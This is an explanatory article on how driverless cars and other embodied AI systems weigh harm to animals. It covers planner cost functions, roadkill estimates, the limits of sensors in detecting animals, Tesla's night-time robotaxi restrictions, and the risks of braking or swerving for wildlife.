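# How Robots, Vehicles and Drones Should Weigh Harm to Animals

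## What the question covers and the terms it needs

An embodied AI system is a machine whose software senses its surroundings and moves physical parts in response. Driverless taxis, robotic lawnmowers and delivery drones are examples. Such machines hit, cut and frighten animals, and a few are built to kill them. Avoiding the harm usually means delay, expense, damaged property or added danger to people, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give an animal's life or comfort against these. Often nobody has decided, but the machine's behaviour still reflects some weighting in practice.

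A driverless car travelling at 50 km/h on a town street might have to respond to a dog stepping off the kerb 25 metres ahead, with a van close behind. Half a second passes before the brakes take effect. Carrying on puts almost all the risk on the dog. Gentle braking (3 metres per second squared) does not help the dog much, since the car still hits it at about 33 km/h. Hard braking (7 metres per second squared) stops the car about four metres short of the dog, but puts the people in both vehicles at risk of a rear-end crash. Swerving shifts the risk to someone not otherwise involved, such as a cyclist, an oncoming driver or a person on the pavement.

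The van driver is following too closely and is arguably at fault, which may matter to a court but does not make the crash less severe. Without the van, braking hard would only spill some coffee.

### From sensing to acting

An automated driving system is the software and sensors that do the whole task of driving without a human driver. It responds to a dog in five steps. Cameras and other sensors detect an object. The software classifies it (dog, child, plastic bag) and predicts where it will go next. The planner, the part of the software that compares possible movements and picks one, then scores each movement with a cost function, a formula in which a lower score is better. Finally, the car brakes or steers.

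Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, described a simple way to score a path by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Estimating the probabilities is the main technical difficulty, and assigning the severities is the main moral one. Goodall's outcomes are property damage, injury and death, with no separate entry for animals. Goodall also pointed out that a human driver improvises in a crash, whereas a programmer has fixed the car's response months or years earlier. Newer systems that learn to drive from recordings may have no explicitly programmed crash response, but their developers still choose the data and training targets beforehand.

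A system can fail to account for an animal at any of the five steps. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from research papers, online videos and expert interviews. At the sensing step, two videos show cars running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software hitting stationary deer that the system had failed to detect at night. At the classifying step, Tesla's in-car display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian, though the display may not match what the planner receives. Prediction fails differently from species to species. One expert noted that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries tend to keep to set paths. These examples establish that the failures happen, but they don't give a failure rate, because people post the startling videos and not the dull ones.

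The planning step can give an animal little weight even when every earlier step has worked. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), David Margines, a product director at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said that for large animals the company prioritizes reducing the potential for human injury. For chipmunks and birds, he said, the software "recognizes that braking or taking evasive action" can itself be dangerous. If engineers cap how hard the car may brake at the last step for anything that is not a person, the dog is less protected, just as it would be with a low score.

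These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. In one case that Tran and colleagues describe, a Waymo car detected a small dog but still hit and killed it, and neither the car nor the safety driver braked. The company said the dog's path had made avoidance difficult. That may well be true, but a bystander watching the collision could not have told a late prediction from a judgement that the dog was not worth braking for.

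### How many animals die on roads

Researchers estimate how many animals traffic kills by counting carcasses on sampled stretches of road and extrapolating. The estimates are large whatever method they use.

Grilo, Koroleva and colleagues (2020), in *Roadkill risk and population vulnerability in European birds and mammals*, estimated that vehicles kill about 194 million birds and 29 million mammals a year on European roads. They took death rates from 90 surveys in 24 countries, trained a statistical model to relate those rates to traits such as body mass and population density, and predicted rates for 423 bird and 212 mammal species. The model explained a little over half of the variation in the observed rates. The researchers treated all paved roads alike and assumed that every species crosses them, and they advise caution with the results.

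Loss, Will and Marra's *Estimation of Bird-Vehicle Collision Mortality on U.S. Roads* (2014) puts the number of birds killed by vehicles in the United States at between 89 and 340 million a year. This estimate combines 20 death rates from 13 studies, whereas earlier figures of 60 to 80 million rested on a single British study. It excludes three roads as statistical outliers, one of which had 91 dead birds per kilometre, so the total depends a good deal on which roads researchers surveyed. For all vertebrates together, the Federal Highway Administration's *Wildlife-Vehicle Collision Reduction Study* (2008) repeats an older estimate of 365 million deaths a year. That figure is still the one usually quoted, but it is hard to reconcile with the upper bird estimate, which would leave only 25 million deaths for all mammals, reptiles and amphibians.

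Raw roadkill counts are almost certainly too low. *The roadkill we never see* (Gomez-Peña, 2026) gives three reasons: many animals die away from the road, many carcasses disappear before anyone looks for them, and surveyors miss some of those that remain. The paper estimates a probability for each and uses these to correct survey counts from around Doñana National Park in south-western Spain. Estimated deaths were 2 to 14 times the recorded number. For small perching birds, surveyors recorded about 8 deaths per kilometre, and the corrected estimate was nearly 49.

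Some carcasses last longer than others, which also distorts the mix of species counted. *A versatile survey method for repeatedly monitoring individual road-kill* describes a 16-kilometre route where birds made up 66% of new carcasses but only 33% of all carcasses present, because small birds last a few days and an occasional hedgehog lasts for years. Grilo and colleagues corrected for how long carcasses stay on the pavement. Their totals would be higher if they included animals that die elsewhere.

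A national project in Spain tried to correct for all three biases. Volunteers covered fixed routes at 304 sites, and the Doñana Biological Station's *Up to 55 million vertebrates may be dying on Spanish roads* (2025) gives a range of 18 to 55 million deaths a year, with amphibians, lizards and small birds among the worst affected. Far more insects die. Scientific American reports a Dutch project in which drivers counted nearly 18,000 squashed insects on their number plates. Extrapolating from that count to the world's roads gives 228 trillion deaths a year, an estimate too rough to show more than that the number is very large.

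Large mammals are fewer and easier to count, and the share of their population killed is more informative than the total. *Estimating Total Roadkill Rate for a US State* (Michel, Waetjen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that vehicles killed about 43,000 mule deer a year in California between 2016 and 2023, roughly a tenth of the state's population. *Traffic Kills Hundreds of Mountain Lions, Tens of Thousands of Deer* (Kerlin, 2026) puts the share at 9.5% for mule deer and about 18% for mountain lions. Both sets of figures come from the Road Ecology Center at the University of California, Davis, so their agreement on deer is not independent confirmation.

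Human drivers cause nearly all of these deaths. The totals describe the traffic that automated vehicles are joining, and they are reliable only as rough orders of magnitude. Wildlife-vehicle collisions, which are crashes between vehicles and wild animals, also kill and injure people. This gives carmakers a safety reason to care about deer that doesn't apply to frogs.

### Limits, margins and the last seconds

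Emergencies, such as a dog in front of a car, are probably the smallest part of the problem. Long before any trip, a company sets the operating limits of its machines, which are the places, hours, speeds and weather in which they may run. During the trip, the software keeps everyday margins, for instance by slowing beside an overgrown verge or keeping well away from a loose dog on the pavement. The car reaches the last seconds before impact, when it must brake, swerve or hit the animal, only if both the limits and the margins have failed.

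Operating limits and everyday margins affect far more animals than emergency manoeuvres do. They apply on every kilometre, while an emergency manoeuvre is possible only when the system has detected an animal in time to act. A lower speed at dusk protects even animals that the sensors miss, such as toads. A margin can also remove the need to weigh an animal's safety against a person's. At 30 km/h, with the same half-second delay, the car in the town street needs about 16 metres to stop under gentle braking, so it halts nine metres short of the dog and the van driver has time to react.

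Evidence from ordinary traffic supports the same conclusion. According to Kerlin, the Davis researchers consider fencing the only known way to reduce roadkill other than reducing traffic, speeds or the number of roads. A taxi company cannot fence a highway, but it chooses its cars' speeds and has much control over where and when they run. Collision rates vary widely by place. Michel and colleagues found up to 5 deer collisions per kilometre in the Sierra Nevada and Modoc region, but at most 1.4 on the South Coast. Time of day also matters, since Grilo and colleagues found that nocturnal mammals were more likely to die on roads. The evidence on traffic volume is mixed. Loss and colleagues cite work in which bird deaths rose with speed and volume, but also several studies that found no link to volume.

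None of these studies tested a driverless fleet. A company that keeps its cars off a forest road at night spares animals only if its customers do not make the same trip in another vehicle.

Much of the writing on driverless cars focuses on the final moment before a crash, usually through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander must choose whom a runaway tram will kill. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) worried that this one puzzle could marginalise the whole field, and proposed treating the ethics of driving as managing everyday risk under uncertainty. This advice seems even better for animals than for people, because so many animals die in collisions that never register as emergencies. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software firm Mobileye, made a similar point when he told Berk that the trade-off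 between safety and speed is "the one thing that really affects ...". An expert whom Tran and colleagues interviewed said that sparing animals makes deliveries slower, and that slower deliveries lose money.

### Accidents, side effects and intended killing

Harm to animals also differs in whether people foresaw or intended it. Some is accidental, as when a car hits a deer that has leapt a barrier onto a road where no one had reason to expect deer. Some is an accepted side effect, which people foresee and do not want but accept for the sake of something else. And some is intended, as when a company builds a robot to kill rats.

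Whether a harm counts as an accident or a side effect depends on knowledge and scale. A driver who hits one hedgehog has had an accident, but a company whose vehicles cover millions of kilometres can forecast roughly how many hedgehogs they will hit next year. If it changes nothing, it has accepted that number, even though each collision still looks like an accident. Harm from braking gently in front of the dog is also a side effect. No one wants the dog dead, but whoever wrote or approved the braking rule knew that following it would sometimes kill a dog. Ethical theories disagree about whether intended killing is worse than unintended killing that is equally predictable.

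### The moral terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Whether an animal is sentient is a factual question, though a very hard one for some animals. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, and no sensor or experiment can settle which beings have it. Many people hold that sentience is enough for moral status. If a car is designed to brake for a dog only to spare the owner a lawsuit or a repair bill, the design gives no weight to the dog's own interests.

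Sentience belongs to individual animals, so concern for it can lead to different priorities from concern for species. Grilo and colleagues predicted that traffic kills about 2.7 house sparrows per kilometre of road each year, but only 0.2 hazel grouse. Yet when they ranked 423 bird species by vulnerability to lasting damage from roads, the hazel grouse came first and the house sparrow 420th. Someone counting suffering would therefore look first at the sparrows, while a conservationist would look first at the grouse.

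Speciesism means giving an interest less weight only because of the species of the being that has it. A person who ranks a dog's death below a human's because the human loses more by dying is giving a reason other than species, so the view is not speciesist, even if it is wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that the aim should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman, and that programmers may favour humans and the animals humans keep as companions. On that account, programming a car to brake for dogs but not for foxes of the same size needs justification. Singer would still prefer such a compromise to no concern for animals at all.

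An animal weight is a number that sets how much a given harm to an animal counts against a given harm to a human. With a weight of 0.001 on death, a thousand dead dogs count as much as one dead person. Some people reject any such trade-off and hold strict human priority, the rule that no amount of harm to animals can justify any added harm to a human. Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost any braking for an animal when a van is behind, because the braking adds a tiny risk to somebody.

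A machine can also have an implied weight, which is the animal weight its behaviour reveals, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose a car brakes hard, saving a dog from certain death, when braking adds a one in ten million chance of a human death, but not when it adds a one in a million chance. Its implied weight for the dog is then between those two fractions. This inference holds only if the car detected the dog and judged the risks correctly. A car that cannot detect dogs behaves the same way as one whose makers gave dogs zero weight, but the two problems need different remedies.

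### Who has raised the question

When Goodall wrote in 2014 about how automated cars should crash, he knew of no published research on the subject. He mentioned wildlife only as an unpredictable obstacle, alongside pedestrians and human drivers. Discussion of harm to the animals themselves came mostly from other work. Tran and colleagues cite Bendel's point that autonomous machines meet pets and wild animals everywhere and disturb, injure or kill them. They also cite Hagendorff and colleagues on speciesist patterns in the data that train AI models, and Mancini, from the field of animal-computer interaction, on algorithms that reinforce prejudice in favour of humans. Newspapers began covering the subject as driverless taxis spread, and covered it more after a Waymo car killed KitKat, a San Francisco shop cat, in 2025.

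Little research has examined actual encounters. Tran and colleagues searched the proceedings of a leading conference on automotive interfaces for the word "animals" and found only passing mentions and papers on anthropomorphism. Their wider review found 45 relevant papers on vehicles, drones and robots, of which nine reported empirical work. The other 36 discussed animals in general terms or only mentioned them.

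## How machines detect animals and which ones they miss

A planner can weigh harm only to animals that the car's sensors detect and its software recognises. Most driverless cars combine several kinds of sensor because each responds to a different physical property of an object.

### What each sensor registers

An ordinary camera records light reflected from the animal, and software detects the animal by its contrast with the background. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, calls dim light and low contrast the textbook weakness of cameras. Darkness makes an animal even harder to detect when its coat is similar in colour to the background. A grey cat on unlit asphalt, for example, differs very little from the road around it, while a white cat under a street lamp is easy to find. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves.

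Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to measure an object's distance and three-dimensional shape, day or night. An animal's size affects detection more than its coat colour does. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so only one or two of them hit a cat 25 centimetres tall. At 100 metres, the cat can fit between two lines.

Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure an object's distance and speed, even in darkness and fog. However, it gives only a rough outline of the object, and a small animal returns a much weaker echo than a car does. A motionless animal is also hard to distinguish from the echoes off the road and verge.

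A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that a warm body gives off, so it needs no light. Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles*, add that it can detect camouflaged animals and pick up body heat through moderate vegetation. But the animal must differ in temperature from its surroundings. A toad at roughly the temperature of the road barely shows, and even a deer stands out less on a hot evening. Windscreen glass blocks the radiation, so the Clemson University team mounted its camera outside the car, on a windscreen wiper.

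That camera had only 256 by 192 pixels, and the team names the camera's short range as the main limitation. If an image 256 pixels wide covers 50 degrees, each pixel spans about 18 centimetres at 50 metres. At that distance, a deer standing side-on would be about eight pixels long, and a cat two or three.

### From raw signal to predicted path

The software has to group neighbouring pixels or lidar points into an object before it can classify an animal. It gives the class it chooses a confidence score, and links detections from successive frames into a track, which it uses to predict the animal's movement.

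Detecting animals reliably takes time. Puppala and colleagues describe a thermal night-vision system, formerly fitted in European cars, that bases its warnings on tracking animals over time. Detection became more accurate as the car approached, and tracking an animal for long enough almost eliminated false alarms. But a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in each half-second of tracking.

Developers also choose how confident the software must be before the car reacts. A low threshold detects more animals, but it also makes the car brake for more shadows and plastic bags, and needless stops are dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, mentions two fatal crashes in October 2025. In each, a Tesla Model 3 stopped dead in a traffic lane and was hit from behind. Whatever caused those stops, they show why engineers don't set the threshold as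 low as possible. If engineers set it higher for animals than for people, they lower the weight given to animals in practice, perhaps without thinking of it as an ethical choice.

### Species in the training data

Detection software learns from labelled examples, and public driving datasets contain few animals. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, labels 23 classes of object but scores detectors on only 10. All animals share one class, which is not among the 10. Waymo's public dataset has four classes, none of which covers animals. Software could therefore rank first on either dataset without detecting any animals. Companies train on much larger private datasets, which may cover animals better, but outsiders cannot check them.

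A detector's score on a broad class can also hide failures on the rarer members of that class. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that nuScenes merges adults, children and police officers into one "pedestrian" class, so the score mostly reflects performance on adults. Similarly, a single "animal" class made up mostly of dogs would hide poor results on foxes.

The species that people photograph, film and study also don't closely match the species that die on roads. In the online videos and discussions that Tran and colleagues collected, 41% of the animal mentions were of domestic animals and none were of hedgehogs. The researchers add that their material is skewed towards the Northern Hemisphere, whereas the animals killed on Australian roads often include wombats, wallabies and possums. If developers gather training images from similar sources, their software will be worst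 at detecting some of the animals that cars hit most often.

A wrong label can be as dangerous as a missed detection. A planner that avoids braking hard for birds will also avoid braking hard for a deer labelled as a bird. Labelling the deer as a pedestrian gives it more protection, but the software will then predict its movement as if it were a person walking. Some systems reduce this danger by avoiding any solid obstacle, whatever its class. That may explain a case reported by Tran and colleagues, in which a Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its display. This fallback works better for a moose than for a kitten, because a kitten is about the size of litter that cars should drive over.

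### Kangaroos, and cats under cars

In 2017 Volvo's engineers reported that their test cars had trouble estimating how far away kangaroos were. The software estimated an animal's distance by using the point where it met the ground, but a hopping kangaroo is often in the air. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a kangaroo 30 metres away whose feet are half a metre up appears to be about 47 metres away. When it lands, it suddenly appears closer. Lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly.

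A car can measure its distance to an animal correctly and still fail to predict where the animal will go next. Tran and colleagues call this the "kangaroo problem". A car that slows down for any deer near the road doesn't need to predict which way it will bolt, so one Reddit user they cite seems too pessimistic in arguing that deer are so erratic that avoiding them may be virtually impossible. An expert they interviewed noted that individuals of the same species also differ. A dog on a lead, a loose dog and a trained service dog call for different predictions, but the software may label all three "dog".

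A car can also lose track of an animal it has already detected. Its sensors face outwards, so a cat that slips under the bumper drops out of view. Tracking software normally deletes an object that it has not detected for a while, because otherwise the car would keep avoiding things that are no longer there. A stationary car needs to assume instead that a cat that went underneath is still there until it detects the cat coming out. KitKat, the San Francisco shop cat, was under a Waymo car when the car pulled away.

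### Systems already on sale

Carmakers have sold animal detection for years, mainly for animals big enough to endanger the people in the car. According to Tran and colleagues, Volvo's Large Animal Detection uses radar and machine learning to assess an animal's size, distance and movement. Mercedes has used infrared cameras and motion-detecting headlights to make large animals easier to see at night.

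According to Volvo's owner's manuals, the company's detection system works best when it has a clear side view of the animal's outline, and it cannot detect an animal that is partly hidden. The system does not help dogs, foxes or hedgehogs. For large animals, it reduces the car's speed by at most 15 km/h, and the braking is most effective above 70 km/h. Slowing from 80 to 65 km/h removes about a third of the energy of the crash, which could save a driver who hits a moose, though the moose would probably still die.

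The European night-vision system that Puppala and colleagues describe had a different limit. It only warned the driver, so whether the animal lived depended on how the driver reacted.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

In recent research, Puppala and colleagues trained a detector on more than 12,000 thermal images of deer from Mars Hill, North Carolina. It detected 96% of the deer (its recall), and 95% of its detections were correct (its precision). In difficult weather, thermal imaging detected 88 to 92% of deer, while ordinary cameras detected fewer than 60%. The system warned the driver within a tenth of a second.

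These figures come from one kind of animal in one area, and precision would probably be lower in ordinary driving, where almost no frames contain deer. At ten frames a second, a detector that raised a false alarm on only one in 10,000 empty frames would still raise one about every 17 minutes.

Detection gets harder as the animal takes up less of the image. Lyu and colleagues, cited by Puppala and colleagues, used software to find deer in thermal images taken from drones. The software scored 95.8 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for objects that looked large, 94.6 for medium ones and 78.9 for small ones. A distant deer and a nearby cat both look small, so these results suggest that both would be harder to detect.

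Thermal cameras seem to detect animals better than ordinary ones, but the difference varies widely between tests. In one comparison that the Clemson team cites, thermal software scored 97.9 in bad weather and colour-camera software scored 19.6. In another, thermal systems found 92% of deer, while traditional spotlight surveys found 54%.

Thermal images of animals are scarce. *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a project that had only 60 real ones. The researchers used AI to convert 514 ordinary wildlife photographs into imitation thermal images, and the best detector scored 96 out of 100 on the imitation data. Conversion is an easy way to get more examples, but it cannot recover heat the original camera never recorded, so an animal too dark to show in the photograph will not appear in the converted image either.

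In *Descriptor*, Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026) offer 4,000 pairs of colour and infrared images from roads around Grenoble, in varied weather and light. The researchers, some of whom work for the infrared sensor maker Lynred, tested detection of pedestrians, not animals. None of these projects tested whether a car can detect a cat 40 metres away on a dark street, the kind of question that matters most to a city taxi company.

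### What bystanders filmed and experts advised

Tran and colleagues collected evidence from outside the laboratory by reviewing 45 papers, 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions, and by interviewing eight experts on ecology, animal behaviour, autonomous vehicles and animal-computer interaction. They left out papers solely about detection algorithms, so most of what they found about detection comes from the videos and Reddit discussions.

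Fifteen of the videos showed road vehicles, mainly Teslas and Waymos, and successful detections outnumbered failures. Teslas slowed, braked or changed course for deer, bears and smaller animals. Waymos appeared to detect dogs reliably, whether the dogs were with their owners or roaming alone. The failures included the two collisions with stationary deer, a Tesla whose driver took over after it missed two dogs at the roadside, and another Tesla that a Reddit user said had hit a dog without reacting. The researchers excluded company promotions and staged tests, which removes one source of favorable footage, but the remaining videos are still not a random sample.

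The experts advised studying the local animals before choosing the hardware. One described a project whose team used both colour and thermal cameras and later learned that cassowaries aren't active at night. Several wanted vets, animal welfare specialists and behavioural researchers involved from the start. Another pointed out that software can make the treatment of animals an explicit setting, which would make the trade-off more transparent. The same expert imagined an operator switching off animal avoidance to save time, and saw this as a reason for regulators to pay attention.

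### An undetected animal has a weight of zero

Explicit settings help only the animals that a car detects. Suppose a company gives dogs and foxes the same animal weight, 0.001, and its cars detect 95% of dogs but only 60% of foxes in time to react. Averaged over all encounters, the effective weight is 0.00095 for a dog, 0.0006 for a fox, and zero for a toad that the sensors never register, whatever weight the company gives it.

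The cost function treats dogs and foxes equally, but the sensors and training data create a gap in how well the car detects them. Raising the weight for both species would not remove that gap, though better detection would narrow it. Until then, a company that knows its cars miss certain animals can still protect those animals by driving more slowly, or by not driving at the times and places where it expects to miss them.

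### Tesla's closing time in Austin

Tesla closes its robotaxi service at night, and Elon Musk has said that gray kittens are the reason. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 and took requests from 6 am to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 pm in all its cities, according to Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. In September 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that 24-hour service was about a month away, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026).

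At the start of October, however, Tesla extended Austin's hours only to 11 pm, giving up seven hours of business a night. The chief executive, Elon Musk, explained the limit in a post that Lambert quotes, writing that the main problem left was how to avoid running over pets that barely show up after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

The difficulty comes partly from Tesla's choice of sensors. As Popa recounts, Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and has never sold a car with lidar. Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and its fleet of about 4,000 runs all night. Musk and Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov each defend their own company's design. Musk argues that extra sensors reduce safety when their readings conflict, and that ordinary cameras can see very well in the dark if AI processes the raw light readings. Dolgov replies that camera-only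 systems stop improving too early.

Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, writes that lidar and radar could certainly detect kittens of any shade. These sensors would remove the problem of colour, but a kitten is still small, and KitKat died under a car that had both. Still, Tesla could have spent money on sensors instead of either limiting its operating hours or putting pets at risk. The carmaker Rivian told Potter's outlet, or the press generally, that lidar now costs a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

 

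How much it costs Tesla to spare a cat by closing early depends on figures the company has not had to disclose. Suppose that closing for an hour at night loses $20 in earnings per car, that each car would have driven 20 kilometres in that hour, and that Tesla's cars hit one cat every 200,000 kilometres at night. Tesla then loses $200,000 for each cat it spares. If its customers go home with human drivers who hit one cat every 400,000 kilometres, closing spares half as many cats and the cost per cat doubles to $400,000. If human drivers hit cats more often than Tesla's cars do, closing early increases the number of cats killed.

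Crash reports are a poor source for how often machines miss animals, because a car that cannot detect a kitten may also fail to register that it has hit one. The worst detection failures are therefore the least likely to appear in these reports. *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (IT之家, 2026) mentions a report that Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator about a robotaxi that hit a dog in Austin in September 2025. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt.

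Pets may not have been Tesla's only reason for the closing time. Tangermann notes that the sun was setting in Austin just after 7 pm, so 11 pm was no darker than 10 pm. Adding an hour at a time could still be sensible, because it limits how much night driving the cars do before the company sees the results. But Potter reports that the regulator was investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility, and a camera that misses a cat in the dark may also miss a person lying in the road. We therefore can't use the seven lost hours to measure how much Tesla values pets alone.

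Tesla soon relaxed the limit. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that closing time in Austin had moved to midnight by 17 October, and the same writer's *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (2026) reports that it was 1 am by 23 October. By 1 November it was 2 am, if a social media post by 奇闻风向标 (2026), *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点*, is right. This timetable is consistent with either a large improvement in Tesla's detection of small animals over four weeks or a decision to accept more pet deaths in return for longer hours.

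## Wildlife collisions on roads: the danger to people and the engineering that reduces it

Hitting a deer sometimes endangers the people in a car, and hitting a moose often does, while hitting a kitten does not. Highway agencies have therefore studied large animals for decades, mainly to protect drivers. Their records are the best available evidence on how dangerous it is for a car to hit an animal, brake for it or steer around it.

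### Deaths and injuries

In 2024, 210 people in the United States died in crashes that began when a vehicle hit an animal, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. That is about 0.5% of the country's road deaths. There were 89 such deaths in 1975 and between 164 and 234 a year over the past decade. In an older review of 147 fatal crashes involving animals, 77% of the animals were deer.

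Very few wildlife collisions kill people. MoneyGeek's consumer guide *Deer-Vehicle Collisions* cites an estimate of about 2.1 million deer collisions a year, which implies at most one human death per 10,000 collisions. Michigan had 58,324 deer crashes in 2024, according to Michigan Traffic Crash Facts. Of these, 14 were fatal, 1,613 injured someone and the rest only damaged property. *Cost–Benefit Analyses of Mitigation Measures Aimed at Reducing Collisions with Large Ungulates* (Huijser, Duffield and colleagues, 2009) cites an estimate of 29,000 injuries a year nationwide, but that estimate dates from 1995.

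Motorcyclists bear much of the risk. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation counted 221 crashes between motorcycles and deer in 2024, which killed seven people, and 17,376 between passenger vehicles and deer, which killed two. Michigan's deer crashes peak in October and November, but deaths nationwide were highest from July to September, probably because more motorcycles are on the road then. Insurance Journal's *Texas Leads Nation in Fatal Crashes with Animals* (2004) reports an IIHS study in which 60% of the people killed inside vehicles were not wearing seat belts.

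Hitting a moose is much more dangerous to people than hitting a deer. In *Cost–benefit analyses of mitigation measures along highways for large animal species*, Huijser, Duffield and colleagues (2022) collected casualty rates from several regions. One set of 1,662 moose collisions in Newfoundland caused 363 injuries, and six of the collisions killed people. The researchers settled on averages of 0.2 injuries and 0.004 deaths per moose collision, against 0.05 injuries and 0.0003 deaths per deer collision. By these figures, a moose collision is about 13 times as likely to kill someone as a deer collision.

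In Sweden, which has many moose and even more roe deer, volunteer hunters dealt with about 74,600 wildlife collisions in 2025, according to *Återrapportering 2025*, the annual report of the hunters' association Svenska Jägareförbundet. The report does not count human casualties. According to a marketing blog by the company Phyron (2022), which is weak evidence, moose collisions killed seven people in Sweden in 2020, and there were 16,000 moose collisions over three years. That would be about one death per 760 collisions, a third of the rate that Huijser and colleagues assume.

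### Deaths from the impact and deaths afterwards

IIHS also divides the 210 deaths by the most harmful event in each crash. For 133 deaths (63%), it was the collision with the animal. Another 26 people died mainly because the vehicle rolled over, 16 because it hit another vehicle and 16 because it hit a fixed object such as a tree. At least 58 people (28%) therefore died mainly from something that happened after the animal was hit. Insurance Journal (2004), however, reported that most deaths in animal collisions occurred when a vehicle ran off the road or a motorcyclist fell off the bike. The two accounts may differ mainly in how they classify a motorcyclist's fall.

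Neither account measures the danger of swerving. The 210 include drivers killed by hitting a tree after clipping a deer, but a driver who swerves, misses the deer and dies hitting the same tree is counted among the 7,979 people killed in crashes with fixed objects that year. If one in 100 of those deaths began with a swerve for an animal, that would add about 80 deaths, more than the 58 from later events after hitting an animal.

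### Stopping in time

A car's stopping distance is its reaction distance plus its braking distance. The car continues at full speed during the reaction time, so the reaction distance grows in proportion to speed. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples it. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), a human who reacts in 1.5 seconds and a machine that reacts in half a second.

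| Speed | Braking distance | Total for a human driver | Total for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 35 m | 21 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 97 m | 69 m |

If a deer appears in the headlights 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, neither a human driver nor an automated system can stop in time. The human hits the deer at about 82 km/h and the automated system at about 40 km/h, with a quarter of the energy. The human could stop short of the deer from at most 73 km/h, and the automated system from at most 92 km/h. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the automated system would need 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

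Half a second is optimistic if the software has to track the animal over many frames to reach the confidence level required for braking. But a car with lidar or a thermal camera may detect the deer before the headlights reach it. At 100 km/h, every extra 28 metres of detection range adds a second of reaction time.

Driving experience doesn't seem to help much in avoiding wildlife. Huijser and Bell (2025), in *Literature Review Highway Wildlife Mitigation for Wisconsin, USA*, report that young drivers have more crashes than others in general, but not more crashes with wildlife. They attribute this to speed, because on most rural highways even experienced drivers go too fast to avoid an animal in the dark.

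### Why a moose comes through the windscreen

A white-tailed deer stands roughly 70 to 115 centimetres at the shoulder and weighs at most about 140 kilograms. The front of an ordinary car hits much of the deer's body directly, so the bumper and crumple zone absorb a good part of the energy.

A moose stands about two metres at the shoulder, and a bull weighs 400 to 635 kilograms, most of it above the height of a car's bonnet. In a collision, the bumper knocks the legs away, which barely slows the car, and the body stays almost where it was while the car drives underneath. The windscreen and roof pillars then hit the body at nearly the car's full speed. These parts are much weaker than the front of the car, and the passengers' heads are just behind them.

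Taller vehicles may not protect people better in collisions with animals. Huijser and colleagues cite Brazilian research in which people in SUVs and pickup trucks were not clearly less likely to die in such collisions than people in ordinary cars.

### What swerving and hard braking do

At high speed, steering around an animal takes less distance than stopping. Moving a car two metres sideways and straightening it again takes about 1.3 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h the car travels 35 metres during this swerve, compared with 55 metres to brake to a stop. At 50 km/h the swerve takes 18 metres and braking takes 14. The two distances are equal at about 64 km/h, so on most town streets swerving has no advantage over hard braking.

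Swerving to avoid a deer on a rural road can kill the driver. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so even a perfectly controlled two-metre swerve puts more than a metre of the car into the next lane or onto the verge. If the next lane carries oncoming traffic, the car could hit another vehicle head-on at their combined speed.

Halfway through the swerve, the car is moving sideways at about 3 metres per second, and the driver has to steer back just as firmly. Steering back half a second late carries the car another 1.5 metres sideways. On flat, dry asphalt most cars will slide before they tip over, though tall vehicles roll more easily. On a soft verge the tyres can dig in and stop while the body keeps moving sideways, and the car rolls.

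Braking hard in a straight line avoids these dangers but can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a second car is following one second behind at 100 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the second hits it at a closing speed of about 38 km/h, even if the second driver brakes just as hard. If the first car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the second driver has plenty of room to react, but the first car needs about 140 metres to stop, so it can brake this gently for a deer only if it detects the deer early.

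### "Don't veer for deer"

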